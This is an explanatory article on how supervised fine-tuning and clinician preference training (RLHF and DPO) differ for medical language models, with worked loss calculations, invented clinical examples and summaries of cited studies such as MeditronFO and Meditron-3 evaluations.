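# Expert preference feedback versus supervised fine-tuning for medical language models

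## What is the difference between fine-tuning on labelled data and learning from expert preferences?

A medical language model produces text about medicine, such as an answer to a clinician's question, a summary of a hospital stay or a draft reply to a patient. Developers usually start with a general model and train it further, most often by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce answers labelled as correct in a dataset. The alternative is preference training, in which someone picks the better of two answers and training makes the model more likely to answer that way. Expert preference feedback is preference training in which clinicians supply the comparisons, ratings or corrections.

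### Language models, and why hospitals retrain them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It generates text by computing a probability for every token that could come next, selecting one, appending it and repeating. The probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's parameters, or weights, which are numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable across an enormous body of general text. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) puts the training text of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, at 15 trillion tokens.

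Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The base version of Llama 3.1 completes it with George W. Bush, then continues through executive orders, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3, a model with further training, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops. Medical developers often add a second round of pretraining on biomedical papers and clinical guidelines, which teaches vocabulary and facts but still trains the model to continue text.

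Hospitals and university laboratories mostly do this work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) call a model "fully open" only if its makers also publish the training data and code. Without these, outsiders cannot audit how the model came to answer as it does.

Privacy is the clearest reason for a hospital to want its own model. Most public chatbots run on a vendor's servers, and sending patient data there may breach the hospital's security rules or the American health-privacy law HIPAA, according to the review *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare*. Running a model on the hospital's own machines avoids the transfer. In *Keeping humans in the loop*, a talk about a model that Lausanne University Hospital retrained, Carra gives further reasons: adaptation to local context, control over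 the model's life cycle, integration with the electronic health record and independence from any single vendor.

Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026) found some quantitative support for local adaptation in *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*. They fine-tuned four public medical models on public datasets, then tested them on notes from a hospital network in Pakistan. The models' F1 scores (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms) for identifying diagnoses, drugs and procedures fell by at least 15%. Fine-tuning on the hospital's own notes recovered much of the loss. However, these were small models of an older design, and GPT-3.5, a general commercial model, did better on the Pakistani notes than on the public data without any local training. The study is therefore stronger evidence for testing a model on local notes than for retraining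 every model.

Running a model in-house also costs money. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, which describes such a system at a German university hospital, reports heavy demands on hardware, engineering and energy. An open model also doesn't always match a commercial one without fine-tuning. Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, tested whether models recognise negated findings in radiology reports, such as "no evidence of dissection". With ten worked examples in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat reached an F1 score of 0.974 and the open-weight Gemma 4 reached 0.957. Much smaller models, fine-tuned on 4,200 reports labelled by the team's own radiologist, scored between 0.982 and 0.985. Ordinary SFT can therefore be enough for a hospital that has a narrow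 task and good labels.

### One question, two kinds of training

An invented case shows what a clinician contributes to each method. A doctor asks a model whether a 78-year-old woman with a bladder infection can take the antibiotic nitrofurantoin. Her kidney function is less than a third of normal, and she takes ramipril for her blood pressure. The dataset has one reference answer, which is no, because her kidneys are too weak to pass enough of the drug into her urine.

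The model drafts two answers to the same question, and both advise against nitrofurantoin. Draft A tells the doctor to check the urine culture and the patient's potassium before choosing another drug. It also tells the doctor to look for fever or flank pain, which would suggest that the infection has reached the kidneys. Draft B recommends trimethoprim instead, which can raise potassium, and weak kidneys and ramipril both add to that risk. A clinician who reads both drafts prefers A.

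SFT uses the question and the reference answer and ignores both drafts. It adjusts the model's weights to make each token in the reference more probable given the tokens before it. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, describe this as training the model "to mimic reference responses". The task is the same next-token prediction as in pretraining, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. Nothing in the data marks any answer as bad. The reference also doesn't distinguish between the two drafts, since both agree with it that nitrofurantoin is the wrong drug.

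Preference training uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. According to Lambert, supervised fine-tuning updates the model on one token after another, while preference methods compare whole responses and show the model what to avoid as well as what to produce.

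The two main methods for training a language model on preference pairs are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). RLHF first trains a separate reward model to score preferred answers higher than rejected ones, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. DPO trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model, using a formula that compares how probable the two answers are before and after the model is adjusted.

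Asking experts to compare answers is useful when experts are scarce, because people often find it easier to judge which of two answers is better than to write a good one (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). *Direct Preference Optimization* also notes a weakness of training models by imitation. A model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, but it should not assert that misconception in half of its replies. The same problem applies to medical models, because medical text is full of outdated advice and hurried notes.

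However, a preference pair records the clinician's choice but not the reason for it. The clinician in the example chose A because of the potassium, but from that pair alone an algorithm could just as easily learn to prefer longer answers or a more cautious tone. Distinguishing these explanations requires many pairs in which length and caution vary independently of clinical merit.

### The training objective and the source of judgement

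The choice between SFT and preference training is separate from the choice of data source, such as exam answers or clinicians' opinions. If a second language model replaces the clinician and picks between drafts A and B, DPO runs exactly as before, even though no doctor has seen the pair. A clinician can also write the full reference answer, and a model that learns from it by SFT is imitating an expert.

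Published studies cover nearly every combination of training method and data source. Savage and colleagues trained models by both methods on exam questions, physicians' labels and text from other AI models. In *Zhongjing*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a Chinese medical model on records of real consultations. At CHUV, the Lausanne hospital, the training signal came from clinicians' evaluations of model answers.

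| Source of judgement | Objective: imitate a reference answer | Objective: separate a better answer from a worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Exam key | SFT on the correct answers to medical board questions (Savage and colleagues) | DPO on the correct answer against a randomly chosen wrong option (Savage and colleagues) |
| Existing records | SFT on doctors' replies in real consultations (Yang and colleagues) | DPO on the reply a doctor sent against a model's draft of it (invented example) |
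| Another AI model | SFT on answers from the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b (Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues) | DPO on pairs that label GPT-4's summary as better than Llama 2's (Savage and colleagues) |
| Clinician | SFT on six clinicians' answers to questions about patient notes (Hasheminasab and colleagues) | Preference training on clinicians' evaluations of model answers (CHUV) |

An experiment that compares SFT on exam answers with DPO on clinicians' choices changes both the training objective and the source of judgement, so either could explain a difference in the results. Savage and colleagues avoided this by using the same preferred answers for SFT and DPO, so their two models differ in the added training stage and its rejected answers.

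Real projects can mix sources that the table separates. In the MeditronFO project, gpt-oss-120b wrote the answers. For questions with a known answer, the model got eight attempts, and the team dropped the question if none matched the answer key. A panel of four clinicians helped write the prompts that generated new questions. Three of the table's four sources therefore influenced this dataset, although the table lists it under one. The Zhongjing consultations were real, but Yang and colleagues found doctors' replies too terse for training and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them in a uniform, friendly style. A model trained on the rewritten replies imitates the substance of what doctors said, but its style comes partly from a chatbot.

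Preference pairs also differ in how much judgement they contain. In one task that Savage and colleagues studied, a physician labelled patients' messages as urgent or non-urgent. The physician's label became the preferred answer and the other label the rejected one. With only two labels, the rejected answer adds no information beyond the physician's label. For the summary pairs in the table, the team always counted GPT-4's version as the better one, without comparing the summaries case by case. A clinician who chooses between free-text drafts A and B adds a judgement that no answer key contains.

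### Why preference training usually comes second

Preference training rarely replaces SFT. Developers usually pretrain or download a model, use SFT to teach it to answer questions in the desired form, and then train it on preferences. Savage and colleagues followed this order, starting DPO from their best SFT model for each task.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes before preference training for technical reasons. The drafts that people compare normally come from the SFT model, and a base model that produced unrelated calendar facts would give a clinician little worth comparing. RLHF and DPO also keep the model close to its starting point so that it doesn't learn to produce odd or repetitive text that scores highly, which means the starting point has to be sound. When preference pairs are available but the SFT model that produced them is not, Rafailov and colleagues first train a model to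 imitate the preferred answers, then run DPO on that model.

Ranking a model's answers also cannot supply a correct answer that none of them contains. Yang and colleagues had this problem when all four of their model's answers to a question were wrong. Ranking them would only have rewarded the least bad answer. The team replaced such answers by hand with a statement that the model did not know, which is a correction rather than a preference.

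A hospital therefore usually has to decide whether preference training after SFT would improve the model enough to justify the computing and clinicians' time it requires, rather than which of the two methods to use.

### A short history

In 2017, researchers used human comparisons to train agents in simulated robotics and Atari games, and from 2019 they applied the approach to language models. The version that became standard appeared in March 2022, when Ouyang, Wu and colleagues presented OpenAI's InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Forty contractors wrote model answers for SFT and then ranked the model's outputs for RLHF. They warn that this fits a model to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", not to human values in general. OpenAI trained ChatGPT, released that November, by nearly the same method. DPO followed in May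 2023 and made preference training practical for groups that lacked the resources for reinforcement learning, though convincing models appeared only that autumn. Medical researchers adopted these methods almost at once. HuatuoGPT, a Chinese medical model of 2023, used feedback from ChatGPT for its RLHF, and that August Yang and colleagues used rankings by six annotators, all physicians or medical postgraduates. SFT nonetheless remained the usual choice for medical models. In June 2026, Sha and colleagues grouped representative medical models under continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, parameter-efficient adaptation (retraining only a small share of the weights) and retrieval of outside documents, with no heading for preference training. General-purpose developers have meanwhile shifted much of their effort to reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where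 a program can check the answer, so no one needs to state a preference.

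## What do clinicians expect that fixed labelled datasets leave out?

Clinicians expect an answer to do more than match a reference. It should cover what matters for the patient, follow current guidelines, suit the hospital's resources, and say when information is missing or a specialist should take over. Clinicians also treat some mistakes as far worse than others. Supervised fine-tuning can miss these expectations because the reference answers do not contain them or because the training objective cannot represent them. Better data can fix only the first problem.

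### How the SFT loss treats a tenfold dose error

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, give the SFT loss in its standard form. For a prompt x and a reference answer made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, it is:

loss = −[log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

Each term in the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to one reference token, given the prompt and the reference tokens before it. A token with a probability of 1 adds nothing, one with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30.

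Suppose the reference is a treatment plan for an adult with a broken leg: "Give 5 mg of morphine intravenously, inject it slowly and monitor breathing." A second plan is identical except that the dose is 50 mg, which could stop the patient's breathing. Two hypothetical models have learned the reference equally well except at two positions, the dose and the word "slowly". For simplicity, the table treats each number or word as a single token.

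| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "5" (reference) | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Probability of "50" | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Probability of "slowly" (reference) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Probability of "gradually" | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Loss from the two reference tokens | 0.51 + 0.11 = 0.62 | 0.11 + 0.51 = 0.62 |

Two otherwise identical models would have the same fine-tuning loss if one wrote a tenfold overdose three times in ten and the other replaced an adverb with a synonym just as often. The loss depends only on the probability of each reference token, not on how the alternatives would affect a patient. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) objected early on that this kind of training does not distinguish important errors, such as made-up facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between synonyms.

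The standard fine-tuning loss also doesn't depend on the size of a numerical error. *From Pixels to Feelings* (2025), which trains models to score images, gives the example of a target token of 2, for which predictions of 1 and 9 are penalised equally. To address this, Number Token Loss, described in *DEL* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026), adds a penalty that grows with the distance between the predicted digit and the correct one. However, numerical distance is a poor guide to clinical harm. An extra 5 mg is trivial in a dose of ibuprofen but dangerous in a daily dose of warfarin. *DEL* also tests such losses on mathematics problems, not on prescriptions.

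### What SFT teaches about wrong answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains only on good examples, but its loss also carries some negative information. The probabilities at each position add up to one, so raising the probability of the target token must lower the combined probability of the alternatives. *SRFT* (2025) describes SFT as increasing the probability of the target tokens and decreasing that of all other tokens in the vocabulary. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) reaches the same conclusion by rewriting the loss for a single token as a contrast between the correct token and every other token.

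The more probability the model currently assigns to a wrong token, the more strongly SFT pushes that token down. In Model 1, "50" therefore gets a much stronger push than an absurd continuation such as "banana". But the overdose "50" in Model 1 gets exactly the same push as the synonym "gradually" in Model 2, because both have a probability of 0.3.

Supervised fine-tuning can even make a whole wrong answer more likely. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred answers from a public set of preference pairs. The rejected answers were not in the training data, but their probabilities rose along with those of the preferred answers, and a rejected answer sometimes ended up more probable than the preferred one.

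The morphine plans show how this can happen. Suppose SFT raises the combined probability of the words the two plans share from 0.001 to 0.1, while the probability of "50" falls from 0.3 to 0.1. The whole overdose plan becomes about 33 times as likely, rising from 0.0003 to 0.01. This happens even though the model now favours the right dose more strongly, because it writes this kind of plan far more often. OPT-350M is tiny by current standards and its training data were general conversations, so the size of the effect in a modern medical model could be quite different.

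### What reference answers leave out

Most datasets record one reference answer per question, although clinicians may accept several. If the reference recommends morphine for the pain of a broken leg, SFT lowers the probability of a nerve block, which might also relieve the pain, just as it would lower that of a harmful treatment. Adding more references per question eases the problem, because the model can then spread its probability over all of them. Hou and colleagues found some support for this in mathematics, where they identified 138 methods of solving the problems in their training data. Datasets with more solutions per problem covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used those methods more often and more successfully on other reasoning tasks.

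References drawn from practice also reflect clinicians' habits and haste, and their quality tends to limit the quality of a model that imitates them. In experiments by Stiennon and colleagues on summarizing Reddit posts, human raters gave the top score to 23% of the reference summaries, 20% of the summaries by a model trained to imitate them, and 45% of those by a model of the same size trained further on human preferences.

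In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical experts checked 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients and marked any statement that the medical records did not support. The team then removed or replaced those statements by hand to make a cleaner training set. A doctor may well have learned an unsupported detail at the bedside, but a model trained on the original summary sees only the records, so it learns to supply details that its input does not contain.

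Guidelines change, but a fixed dataset keeps the advice that was current when it was compiled. Giving the model the new guideline in the prompt helps but doesn't solve the problem. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 revisions to guideline recommendations and gave 14 models both the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline. MedGemma-27B, Google's open-weight medical model, recognised the change in 94.1% of cases but applied it in full in only 60.4%. For the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 98.0% and 77.9%.

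Outdated advice accounted for only a small part of that gap. In Qwen3-4B, the model Zeng and colleagues studied most closely, 41.5% of answers failed to apply the revision in full, but only 5.9% kept superseded content. Common errors included leaving out an important condition and misstating the recommendation's strength. The study didn't vary the models' training data, so it cannot show how much old references contributed.

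Exam questions normally contain all the facts needed to choose an answer, and the options are fixed. On a ward, the right response might be to ask for a missing potassium result, choose a drug that the local pharmacy stocks or send the patient to a larger hospital. If none of these is among the options, a model trained on the answer key gets no practice in recommending them. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues cite two evaluations that found this weakness. In CRAFT-MD, models that did very well on exam-style questions did significantly worse when the same cases were presented as open-ended conversations with patients. In MedHELM, models with near-perfect scores on licensing exams did much worse on clinical decision support and administrative tasks.

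The same gap can lead to harm from omission, because if a reference answer leaves out a safety warning, SFT teaches the model to leave it out too. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested models on questions that doctors had sent to specialists and counted harm from missing advice as well as from bad advice. According to *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which summarises the results, recommendations had the potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. SFT is unlikely to be the only cause. *IatroBench* (2026) found more harm from omission than from harmful advice in all six models it tested, including Claude Opus and GPT-5.2, whose developers use much more than SFT to train them.

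Finally, SFT usually trains a model on text that it did not write. During training, the model predicts each token from the preceding words of a correct reference, but in use it predicts from its own earlier words, which may contain a mistake. If it writes the wrong dose, such as "50 mg", it has to continue from a plan unlike any in its references, which include no examples of noticing and correcting the error. Stiennon and colleagues list this mismatch among the reasons why imitation can produce poor answers.

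The source of training examples can matter more than the source's ability. Hou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on correct solutions to mathematics problems, written either by a stronger model or by a version of the same model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. Solutions from the version of the same model led to better results on reasoning tasks outside mathematics. A mixture with 30% of the solutions from the stronger model did better still.

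### How Meditron-3 performed in intensive care

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical Large Language Models in Intensive Care Medicine*, Klug, Burger and colleagues (2026) looked for these shortfalls in Meditron-3, an open medical model with 70 billion parameters. Specialists from a Swiss university hospital wrote 200 clinical questions about intensive care, and the model generated two independent answers to each. The experts voted for the answer they preferred, then rated it from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. Eight experts produced 788 answer evaluations.

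On a five-point scale, the model's mean scores were highest for communication and clarity (4.10) and fairness (4.07), lower for alignment with guidelines (3.33), and lowest for relevance and completeness (3.06). Results were consistent across subspecialties, so a single weak subspecialty does not explain them. The experts agreed only fairly well on which answer was better, but the full-point gap between clarity and completeness is large. Because the experts rated the answer they had preferred, the averages probably overstate the model's quality.

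This pattern is a risk for users because a clearly written answer gives them little sign that something is missing. A busy doctor may spot a confused explanation more easily than a missing precaution.

The study shows a shortfall but does not prove that SFT caused it. The base model may have known too little about intensive care. To test whether SFT was the cause, the team would have needed a second model, built from the same base by another method and rated on the same questions. A similar pattern appears in a model trained by reinforcement learning. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a clinician rated the model's answers to 56 questions about the heart. Patient communication scored highest, at 4.05, while completeness scored 3.59 and safety 3.52. This evidence is weak because there was only one rater and the scores varied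 widely, but it suggests that answers that are clear yet incomplete are not unique to SFT.

### The case for SFT: MeditronFO

The strongest case for SFT is that many of its apparent limits disappear when the references are better. MeditronFO is a good test because Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used SFT alone, without any preference training, and put their effort into the data. The final dataset has 533,888 examples:

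- 195,538 come from existing public sets of medical questions.
- 184,540 are new questions modelled on those sets.
- 129,767 are questions generated from clinical guidelines.
- 24,043 are vignettes (short written patient cases) modelled on difficult cases that clinicians wrote.

The four clinicians who helped write the generation prompts made changes that would not have come from an answer key. They narrowed an instruction against "outdated" treatments, because an older treatment may be the right one where resources are scarce. They also asked for more detail about the patient's setting and the course of the disease, and removed wording that assumed an American hospital.

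The team applied the same dataset to six base models. The table gives the average score on four multiple-choice medical tests and the score on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that an LLM judge marks against criteria written by physicians. Longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench, so the last column shows the change after adjusting for length.

| Base model | Multiple-choice average, before and after SFT | HealthBench, before and after SFT | HealthBench change, adjusted for length |
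|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | 50.6 → 55.9 | 39.4 → 49.3 | +4.6 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 52.1 → 57.0 | 26.6 → 41.6 | +9.1 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 53.0 → 53.2 | 39.9 → 43.5 | −3.3 |
| Apertus-8B | 46.5 → 49.8 | 26.0 → 42.1 | +6.1 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 44.6 → 44.4 | 18.7 → 34.0 | +8.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 58.7 → 59.3 | 55.4 → 56.2 | −1.4 |

The two Apertus models improved on both measures. OLMo's gain on the multiple-choice tests is less certain because its base version often failed to state its choice in the required format. When the team read the answers more leniently, the gain shrank from 4.9 points to 1.7. Gemma-3-27B, the strongest base model, gained only 0.6 points on these tests, which is within the margin of error. Its small gain on HealthBench became a loss after the adjustment for length.

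MedGemma-27B is a useful comparison for SFT on this dataset because Google built it from the same base model, Gemma-3-27B. MedGemma scored 66.0 on the multiple-choice tests of medical knowledge, against 59.3 for the MeditronFO version, so the base model still had room to improve. On HealthBench, the MeditronFO version led by 1.4 points before adjusting for length and trailed by 2.2 after. On open-ended vignettes, it won 57.1% of comparisons with MedGemma, counting ties as half. Those comparisons were scored by automatic judges that agree moderately well with clinicians.

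The detailed HealthBench results are more favourable to SFT. Completeness rose by 19 to 32 points in four of the six models, and the largest gains by topic included emergency referrals, at 20 to 25 points, and seeking missing context. Exam keys leave out these skills, and the models improved at them by imitating references that demonstrated them. However, communication quality fell in four of the six models, the reverse of what Klug and colleagues found in Meditron-3. The difference suggests that the balance between clarity and completeness depends heavily on the references. Some of the improvement in completeness probably came from longer answers, since those of Apertus-8B roughly tripled in length.

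SFT on this dataset also lowered Apertus-8B's score on a test of following precise instructions, from 70.1% to 38.6%. When the team had a different AI model write the reference answers, the score fell only to 49.5%, so the style of the original references caused part of the drop.

The experiment also does not show how much the clinicians contributed, because the team did not train a version with the original prompts. Removing the vignettes modelled on clinicians' cases lowered the automatic judge's preference for Apertus-8B's answers, but not for Apertus-70B's. Removing the existing public questions worsened the results most overall. The data also still contain errors. One clinician rejected 10 of 60 items in an earlier version of the dataset. The team then changed its process, but two AI judges still flagged roughly a tenth of the items sampled from the final version.

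Results for MeditronFO differ between versions of LiGHT Lab's *Fully Open Meditron* (2026). In the May version, which used 46,469 guidelines, Apertus-70B gained 6.6 points on an average that includes HealthBench. In the latest version, which uses 14,192 guidelines, just over half of them from Drugs.com, the gain is 6.2 points.

### Which faults lie in the data and which in the objective

Most of the faults are in the data. A hospital can replace outdated reference answers, correct hasty ones and add other acceptable answers without changing the training loss. It can write cases where the right response is to ask a question or call a specialist. It can also have clinicians approve or correct answers drafted by the model, then train on those, which keeps the reference answers close to what the model would write itself.

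Hou and colleagues provide the best evidence that training data can explain weaknesses people attribute to SFT. When SFT used one correct solution per mathematics problem, it did worse than reinforcement learning on other kinds of reasoning. The difference disappeared when SFT used about 138,000 solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had used. SFT did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of those solutions came from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% came from a stronger model. Reinforcement learning was still necessary, because it produced the model that wrote most of the best training data. About 98,000 of the 138,000 solutions ended in a wrong answer. They may have helped because some of their intermediate steps were sound, but few hospitals would want to train a model on treatment plans that recommend the wrong dose.

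Even with perfect reference answers, the standard fine-tuning loss has two faults. It cannot give a fatal dose more weight than a synonym, and it never compares a whole good answer with a whole bad one. Developers can reduce the first problem by giving extra weight to doses and other critical tokens, but someone then has to decide which tokens are critical in each answer. Preference pairs address the second problem. If a clinician prefers a plan with 5 mg of morphine to an otherwise identical one with 50 mg, the comparison concerns only the dose. But the data would record a choice between "slowly" and "gradually" in the same way, without showing that the dose matters more.

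## How does a clinician's choice between two answers change a model's weights?

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a numerical loss, so RLHF and DPO must convert a clinician's choice between two answers into a number. Both assume that every answer has a hidden score, and that the larger the gap between two scores, the more often clinicians choose the higher-scoring answer. The formula linking scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952.

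### From choices to scores

If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a clinician prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 between the scores gives 0.5, and a large positive gap gives a probability close to 1. Solving the formula for the gap gives ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of clinicians who prefer A and ln is the natural logarithm. If 70 of 100 clinicians prefer A, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If 90 prefer it, the gap is about 2.20. Only the gap matters, since adding 10 to both scores leaves the probability the same.

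The model also assumes that the gaps between scores add together. Suppose 70% of clinicians prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C. The two gaps sum to 1.69, so the model predicts that 84% will prefer A to C. If only 70% do, no set of scores fits all three results, even though the clinicians rank the answers consistently. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a larger model cannot remove this kind of error, because it comes from giving each answer a single score.

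### The reward model and the RLHF objective

A hospital rarely has 100 opinions on one pair of answers. More often, one clinician judges each pair and the pairs come from different cases. RLHF therefore trains a reward model on all the pairs together, so that it can score answers nobody has compared. Developers often build it by adding a layer to the SFT model that outputs one number, according to Rafailov and colleagues. Its loss for one pair is:

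loss = −ln σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer)

If the two answers have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 0.85, the loss is 0.36, and if it trails by 0.85, the loss is 1.20. When clinicians split 70–30 over many nearly identical pairs, a gap of 0.85 gives the lowest average loss. Training therefore moves the reward model towards the Bradley-Terry gap even if no panel votes on any one pair.

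In the second stage, RLHF adjusts the language model to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × average of ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, usually the SFT model. Both averages are over answers generated by the model being trained. The second average, called the KL divergence, is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. β sets how heavily the KL divergence counts against the reward.

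The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those the clinicians compared. The penalty also keeps the language model from producing the same high-scoring answer every time.

Ordinary gradient methods cannot differentiate through the sampling of words, so this stage uses reinforcement learning. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), has the model write answers, scores them, and makes those that score better than expected more likely. Estimating the expected score usually requires another model about as large as the language model. Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, cite the computing burden as a reason to look for alternatives.

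### How DPO does without a reward model

DPO starts from the same objective and rearranges it:

1. For any given reward r, the best possible model has a known formula: π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). It takes the starting model and multiplies the probability of high-reward answers. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all answers to prompt x add up to one.
2. Solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = β ln[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β ln Z(x). Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which is far too expensive.
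3. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain β ln Z(x), so it cancels.
4. Putting this difference into the reward model's loss, with the model in training in place of π*, gives the DPO loss.

For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, that loss is:

loss = −ln σ(β × {ln[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − ln[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]})

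The first logarithm measures how much the probability of the preferred answer has changed since training began, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. Each answer's score is now β times its logarithm, so the language model also serves as the reward model. Training needs only the answer pairs and the frozen copy of the model.

The derivation shows that RLHF and DPO share an ideal solution, but they may not reach it equally well from limited data. Rafailov and colleagues compared them on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge. DPO's summaries beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, and PPO's did so 57% of the time. On news articles, which were not used to train either method, DPO's summaries beat the references 36% of the time and PPO's 26%. The models had at most 6 billion parameters.

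DPO doesn't reduce the number of expert judgements needed. Vahdati, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding large language models for radiology*, report that the demand for radiologists' feedback has held back RLHF in radiology. They also list DPO as not prone to reward-model bias. DPO does avoid errors from a separate reward model, but it fits a score to the same expert choices, so any bias in those choices remains.

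### One update, worked through

In the invented nitrofurantoin case, the clinician preferred draft A to draft B. Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.693.

The update then changes the weights to make each token of A more likely and each token of B less likely, given the words before it. Suppose that after some steps A is 2 nats more likely than under the starting model and B is 3 nats less likely. A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so A has become about 7.4 times as likely and B about one-twentieth as likely. With β = 0.1:

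| | Before training | After these steps |
|---|---|---|
| Change in draft A (preferred) | 0 | +2 nats |
| Change in draft B (rejected) | 0 | −3 nats |
| Margin: β × (change in A − change in B) | 0 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |
| Implied probability that a clinician prefers A | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.474 |
| Strength of the next push | 0.050 | 0.038 |

An increase of 2 nats in an answer's log-probability makes the whole answer about seven times as likely. If that increase is spread evenly over 200 tokens, each token becomes only 1% more likely.

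The last row is β × σ(−margin), which multiplies both the upward push on A and the downward push on B. It is smaller when the model ranks the pair correctly and larger when it ranks the pair incorrectly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

The formula also shows how comparing the 5 mg and 50 mg morphine plans singles out the dose. The words before the dose have the same probability in both plans, so their contributions cancel. The words after it are also the same, but their probabilities depend on the dose, so their contributions cancel only roughly. DPO still gives every token equal weight, as Liu and colleagues point out. Some variants train on individual phrases instead.

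### What beta controls

A higher beta keeps the trained model closer to its starting point. To match a 70–30 split among clinicians, DPO has to open a gap of 0.85/β nats between the changes in the two answers. Medical projects have chosen very different values:

- *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), which trains models to draft replies to patients, uses 0.01. The gap would be 85 nats.
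- Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, used 0.1, which gives 8.5 nats.
- Liu and colleagues used 0.3, which gives 2.8 nats.

Low values of β turn a majority opinion into near-certain behaviour. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often and 70% of clinicians prefer A. With β = 1, the ideal trained model would choose A over B 70% of the time. With β = 0.1, it would write A about 4,800 times as often as B. It would almost never give the answer preferred by the other 30%, even if they had a good reason for it, such as their pharmacy not stocking a drug.

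Beta does not strictly limit how far the model can move. Most pairs record only one clinician's choice, but the loss treats it as though everyone agreed. Unless similar pairs favor the opposite choice, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so repeated passes over the same pairs keep widening it. This can ruin a model's accuracy, which collapsed when Liu and colleagues trained for two and ten passes instead of one. Rafailov and colleagues had earlier noticed a slight decline late in one of their runs and asked whether it was over-optimization.

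### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. In the worked example, A rose by 2 nats and B fell by 3. If A had instead fallen by 2 nats and B by 7, the margin would still be 0.5 and the loss 0.474, but the model would write the clinician's preferred answer about a seventh as often as before.

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so if both answers become less likely, others must become more likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirmed this shift towards answers outside the training data. In a medical project, no clinician has compared those answers with any others.

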